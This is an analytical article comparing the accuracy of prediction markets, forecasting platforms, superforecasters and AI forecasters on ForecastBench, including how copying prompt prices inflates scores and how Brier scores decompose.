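### Copying by AI forecasters

The platforms also supply test questions for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 questions in each round. Half come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and INFER, another forecasting site. FRI generates the rest from sources such as Wikipedia and economic databases. For each question from a platform, forecasters see the platform's probability from ten days before their answers are due, so an AI system can do fairly well by repeating the probability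 in its prompt.

This became important in July 2026, when FRI reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On the platform questions, an AI system called Cassi ranked above the superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the humans had answered only once, in July 2024. It also pointed out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters had beaten teams of bots in every comparison Metaculus had run.

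Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by handing back the price from the prompt unchanged. The calculation follows FRI's scoring rule:

1. FRI takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Someone who matched that price exactly would get 0.
2. It adds the market's average Brier score, 0.0769, and converts the total *s* to an index, 100 × (1 − √*s*). Matching the due-date price gives about 72.3.
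3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and its Brier score is about 0.0076 worse. Copying it therefore gives 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.9.

By this measure, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August 2026 did no better than a copier. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Dominus also tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market, while none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The test uses the due-date price, which was not in anyone's prompt, so it is harder than the article suggests when it describes forecasters as losing to the price they were shown.

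The effect of the prompt is clearest in FRI's own baseline models, which answered the same questions with and without the price. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With it they scored 68.1, still lower than if they had repeated the price.

It is harder to tell how much the outside entries copied the market price. One anonymous system was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its forecasts. But a system could have looked up a newer price. Also, about half of the platform questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where most sensible forecasts would be close together anyway. The superforecasters had the market price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

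## Which platform has been more accurate?

A site's average score depends on its questions as well as its forecasters. If only 5% of the events on a site happen, someone who answers 5% to everything gets a Brier score of about 0.048 (lower is better) without knowing anything about any particular event. On a site where half of the events happen, a far more knowledgeable forecaster who always says 90% or 10%, and is right nine times in ten, gets a worse score of 0.09.

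### Site-wide scores

The critic who complained on the Effective Altruism Forum about Manifold's donations also argued that its forecasts were poor. Metaculus reported an average Brier score of 0.111, and Manifold's was 0.168. The critic thought this was a big gap, but admitted that the two sites' questions were not all the same.

A Manifold employee agreed that Metaculus had performed better, but said that users had created more than 130,000 markets on Manifold and that personal questions tend to score worse than objective ones about science. This defence is reasonable, since most traders have little idea whether a stranger will finish a novel. But we can't tell from the averages alone how much of the gap it explains.

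A platform's score also depends on when its forecasts are measured. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* (2026) gives Polymarket a score of 0.025, using prices from 24 hours before settlement. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who launched the play-money market Hypermind, quotes 0.165 for Polymarket in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (2026). His figure comes from Brier.fyi, an independent project that matches questions across platforms, and uses prices from halfway through each market's life on 259 markets that had close counterparts elsewhere.

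The Manifold employee also said that Manifold generally did better than Kalshi and Polymarket, and pointed to Calibration City, a sister site of Brier.fyi that charts each platform's calibration. This is weak support, because a calibration chart covers each site's own questions and does not measure overall accuracy. The critic added that the chart used bigger dots to show Manifold's much larger number of questions, when it should have shown the margins of error.

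Later data from Calibration City suggest that Manifold could not have been far ahead on calibration. In the figures Servan-Schreiber used in July 2026, prices differed from actual frequencies by an average of 1.6 percentage points on Kalshi and 2.0 on Polymarket. These averages depend heavily on which questions are included. Of Kalshi's 347,373 markets, 305,064 stood between 45% and 50% at their midpoint, mostly because Kalshi runs many short-term contracts that are close to coin flips. Without the markets in that range, Kalshi's average error falls to 0.7 points and Polymarket's rises to 2.6.

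### Manifold on matched questions

A Metaculus employee made a fairer comparison, using 64 yes/no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. The employee scored both sites' forecasts continuously while both versions of a question were open, so each day a site was slow to react to news worsened its score. Metaculus averaged 0.084 and Manifold 0.107 (lower is better). Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions, a difference that would be very unlikely if the sites were equally good and the questions were independent.

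However, the questions were not independent. The user who ran the bot picked them by personal taste, mostly from Metaculus's effective altruism category and about Ukraine, so many answers depended on the same war. All of them came from Metaculus and probably suited its users better.

Metaculus also had many more forecasters on most of these questions. One commenter guessed some of the Manifold markets had attracted fewer than ten trades and were obviously mispriced. The employee saw no sound way to correct for the difference in numbers with so little data, but suspected Metaculus would still have won with equal numbers of forecasters. Manifold's prices had more sudden spikes, which another commenter blamed on inexperienced traders who did not realise how far a large bet would move a small market. That commenter said Manifold had since made its markets harder to move.

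The yearly forecasting contest on Scott Alexander's blog offers another set of shared questions. Manifold finished at the 99.5th percentile in 2022. In 2023, according to the critic, it did worse than a plain average of forecasts from as many individuals as had traded in each market. The evidence from the two contests is therefore mixed, and each covers only one year's events.

The comparison most relevant to play money would be between Manifold and Polymarket. In 2025 an undergraduate planned one for a thesis, using at least 150 pairs of markets with identical resolution criteria. The student intended to score each site by the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome a week before settlement, then randomly swap the two sites' scores within each pair, thousands of times, to see how often chance alone would put Polymarket as far ahead. The student also opened a market on the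 result, and Manifold users gave Polymarket a 44% chance of a statistically significant win. The student does not seem to have published the result.

Copying would complicate that result. Suppose Polymarket correctly puts an event at 80%, while Manifold's traders, left to themselves, would put it at 60%:

- **Polymarket** has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.
- **Manifold without copying** has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20.
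- **Manifold after copiers close half the gap**, at 70%, has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.17.

Copiers who close half of the price gap therefore remove three quarters of Manifold's disadvantage. Any question that researchers can match across two sites is also one where traders had another price to copy. Matched questions therefore probably make Manifold look more accurate than it would be without copying, and more accurate than it is on the many questions that appear on no other site. The copying matters to somebody who sees 80% on both sites and takes it for two independent opinions, though not to somebody who only wants a good forecast.

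Copying can also help Metaculus, because its forecasters can look at market prices. The employee who compared the 64 questions could not tell how much the sites had influenced each other, and jokingly suggested that a Manifold user write a program to trade on Metaculus's forecasts.

### A million forecasts

In October 2026, *PNAS* published a much larger study by Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University. The team used 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subject areas, and were made from a few hours to several years ahead. The main result was that events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, which Tabarrok (2026) praised in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

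The team found this pattern across platforms and in many subject areas, but the platforms made consistent errors in some of the most important ones. Their probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections. Somebody using a forecast about a war should therefore probably lower the probability a little.

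The pooled figure is weak evidence of Metaculus's own accuracy. Metaculus had resolved only about 11,900 questions by July 2026, so if each question counted once, it can have supplied little more than 1% of the total. *The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version of the study, described all the forecasts as "market-implied probabilities", although Metaculus has no market.

Good calibration on all four sites also doesn't mean they are equally accurate. Decker (2026) pointed out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that a sports market that named winners with certainty and was wrong in 1% of games would be slightly less well calibrated than one that gave every team a 50% chance, but far more informative.

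He split the Brier score into three parts to make the difference clear. Put all forecasts of the same probability into one group. For group *k*, let *n*ₖ be the number of forecasts, *p*ₖ their probability and *o*ₖ the share of the events that happened. If *N* is the total number of forecasts and *o* the share of all events that happened, then:

Brier score = Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²/*N* − Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)²/*N* + *o*(1 − *o*)

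The first part is the calibration error. The second measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and better separation lowers the score. The third depends only on the questions.

Suppose two sites forecast the same questions, half of which come true. One gives 60% for half of the questions and 40% for the rest, the other gives 80% and 20%, and both are perfectly calibrated. For both sites, the first part is 0 and the third is 0.25. The second part is 0.1² = 0.01 for the cautious site and 0.3² = 0.09 for the bolder one. They therefore score 0.24 and 0.16, although a calibration study would rate both as perfect.

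The *PNAS* team's results show the same distinction. According to NEWSru.co.il, the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, and then became more accurate mainly because forecasters got better at telling which events would happen.

### Does real money make forecasts better?

Servan-Schreiber has argued for more than twenty years that prediction markets do not need real money. In the early 2000s he ran NewsFutures, a free play-money market with small cash prizes. The economist Justin Wolfers thought markets did need real money, and the two bet a bottle of wine on it, as Servan-Schreiber recalled in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026).

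They and the computer scientist David Pennock compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, an Irish real-money exchange, over more than 200 American football games. They also entered both markets in a forecasting contest against 1,947 individuals. NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth, and Wolfers sent the wine.

Servan-Schreiber's business interest is less of a worry here because Wolfers had bet on the other side. A gap of two places among nearly 2,000 entrants is small enough to treat as a tie. A bigger problem is that bookmakers publish odds on every professional football game, so NewsFutures traders could have followed those odds or TradeSports prices. The experiment shows that a play-money market can give prices as good as a real-money one when both exist, but not whether it would if only play money existed.

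He later compared Hypermind with PredictIt and the British exchange Betfair on four political surprises: Brexit, Donald Trump's nomination, Trump's election and Emmanuel Macron's election in France. Hypermind was the most accurate each time, by an average of 16% over PredictIt and 17% over Betfair. But four events remembered for being surprising are a poor test, because when an outsider wins, the market that was least sure of the favourite gets the best score. If one market gives the outsider a 30% chance and another gives it 20%, they score 0.49 and 0.64 when the outsider wins, and 0.09 and 0.04 when the favourite wins (lower scores are better).

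Hypermind's July 2026 report is much broader, covering 1,141 markets and 981,180 trades since May 2014. It compares Hypermind's average Brier score with those of Polymarket and Kalshi on the markets selected by Brier.fyi. Because the sites cover different subjects, Servan-Schreiber also recalculated the two exchanges' scores as if they had Hypermind's mix of subjects, which is 70% elections and geopolitics.

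| Site | Markets | Score on its own mix | Score on Hypermind's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 1,141 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Polymarket | 259 | 0.165 | 0.155 |
| Kalshi | 183 | 0.199 | 0.151 |

Changing the mix of topics moves Kalshi from well behind Polymarket to slightly ahead of it, though its forecasts stay the same. The correction is also rough, because only about 13 of Kalshi's 183 markets were about economics, but they make up 21% of its corrected score.

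Servan-Schreiber wrote that a conclusive test would need forecasts made at the same times on identically worded questions, and that no such data were available. He concluded that Hypermind was "very likely in the same ballpark" as the real-money exchanges. The report scores each candidate in a multi-way race as a separate question, which favours Hypermind because most candidates are easy to rule out. This probably explains little of the gap, because Hypermind's two-outcome markets, which are unaffected, averaged about 0.125 on the same scale over their full duration.

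Hypermind's result can't be applied directly to Manifold. Everyone on Hypermind starts with the same amount of play money and nobody can get more, so bad traders lose their influence permanently. Manifold sells mana and gives it away for activities such as daily betting streaks. Hypermind has also paid its best traders €72,000 in prizes. The report therefore supports only play money with a strict budget and modest rewards, not play money in general.

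Decker asked whether more money makes Polymarket more accurate. To answer this, he needed money that arrived in a market by chance. He could not just compare large markets with small ones, because people bet more on subjects that interest them, and those subjects may be easier or harder to predict.

Decker's solution was to follow traders' winnings. Suppose two people bet on opposite sides of an election that the market puts at 50/50. One usually bets on the weather in New York and the other on basketball. The winner will probably put some of the money into their usual markets, so the election result sends extra money to either weather or basketball for reasons unrelated to how predictable they are. Decker also simulated how much each market could be expected to receive regardless of who won, and subtracted that amount.

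Decker found that the extra money did not change accuracy in the short run, because it did not move prices. This fits with the Hypermind results, but it doesn't show that a market with no money at all would be as accurate. His experiment only compared Polymarket with and without a little extra money, and traders had plenty to lose in both cases. Decker also thought that traders who expect a large market probably put more work into their forecasts.

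### Markets against scored forecasts

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes experiments that randomly assigned some people to trade in prediction markets and others to give probabilities, which they could update whenever they liked and which were scored once the answers were known. The best versions of the second method, combined with the best formulas for weighting people's answers, were often at least as accurate as the markets. Random assignment rules out the explanation that one method attracted better forecasters, which is always possible when comparing Metaculus with Manifold.

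Good Judgment has tested its superforecasters against Polymarket. The company sells their predictions, so it benefits if they win. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared the two on 25 interest-rate meetings of the American, European, British and Japanese central banks. For each meeting, both gave probabilities that the bank would raise rates, cut them or leave them unchanged.

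Across 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters had an average score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159, and the superforecasters were more accurate on 76% of days. Because some meetings had many more days of forecasts than others, Karvetski also averaged the scores within each meeting before averaging across meetings. This gave 0.102 for the superforecasters and 0.126 for Polymarket.

Karvetski, a senior data scientist at Good Judgment, used every meeting and day for which both sides had forecasts, which kept him from picking favourable dates. But Good Judgment chose the subject, and it had already reported beating futures markets on interest rates three years in a row. The 1,756 days also cover only 25 outcomes, so if a bank surprised Polymarket once, the same mistake could count against it for weeks. The test is good evidence against Shayne Coplan's claim that Polymarket is the most accurate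 source available on everything. It is weaker evidence about other subjects, and it doesn't measure the accuracy of ordinary Metaculus users, who aren't selected for their track records.

Markets have done better against election models based on polls. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared Polymarket and Kalshi with two such models on the 2024 presidential race. Both exchanges beat both models in every state studied, and Polymarket was slightly ahead of Kalshi. But Trump won all the close states, so anyone who leaned towards him did better in all of them. On control of the House of Representatives, a trader who bet according to FiveThirtyEight's model would have made 32 cents per dollar against Kalshi's prices and 40 cents against Polymarket's. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts were open for only six days, attracted little money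 and were less accurate.

A *New York Times* analysis of the 2026 midterms, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets did no better than election forecasts until shortly before the vote. They then pulled ahead as the polls and forecasts became stale.

Good Judgment compared its superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 Senate races, using forecasts from the day before the election (*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races*, 2026). The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, won in Alaska, where the result was still unknown. If she lost, the scores become 0.108 and 0.130.

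Three races, all won by Democrats, account for about three quarters of the difference between 0.086 and 0.101. The superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance in Iowa, 85% in Ohio and 84% in Michigan, while Polymarket gave 43%, 74% and 75%. Polymarket came closer in Maine and Nebraska. As with Trump's states in 2024, a forecaster who was right about the national mood would have scored better in several races at once, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.
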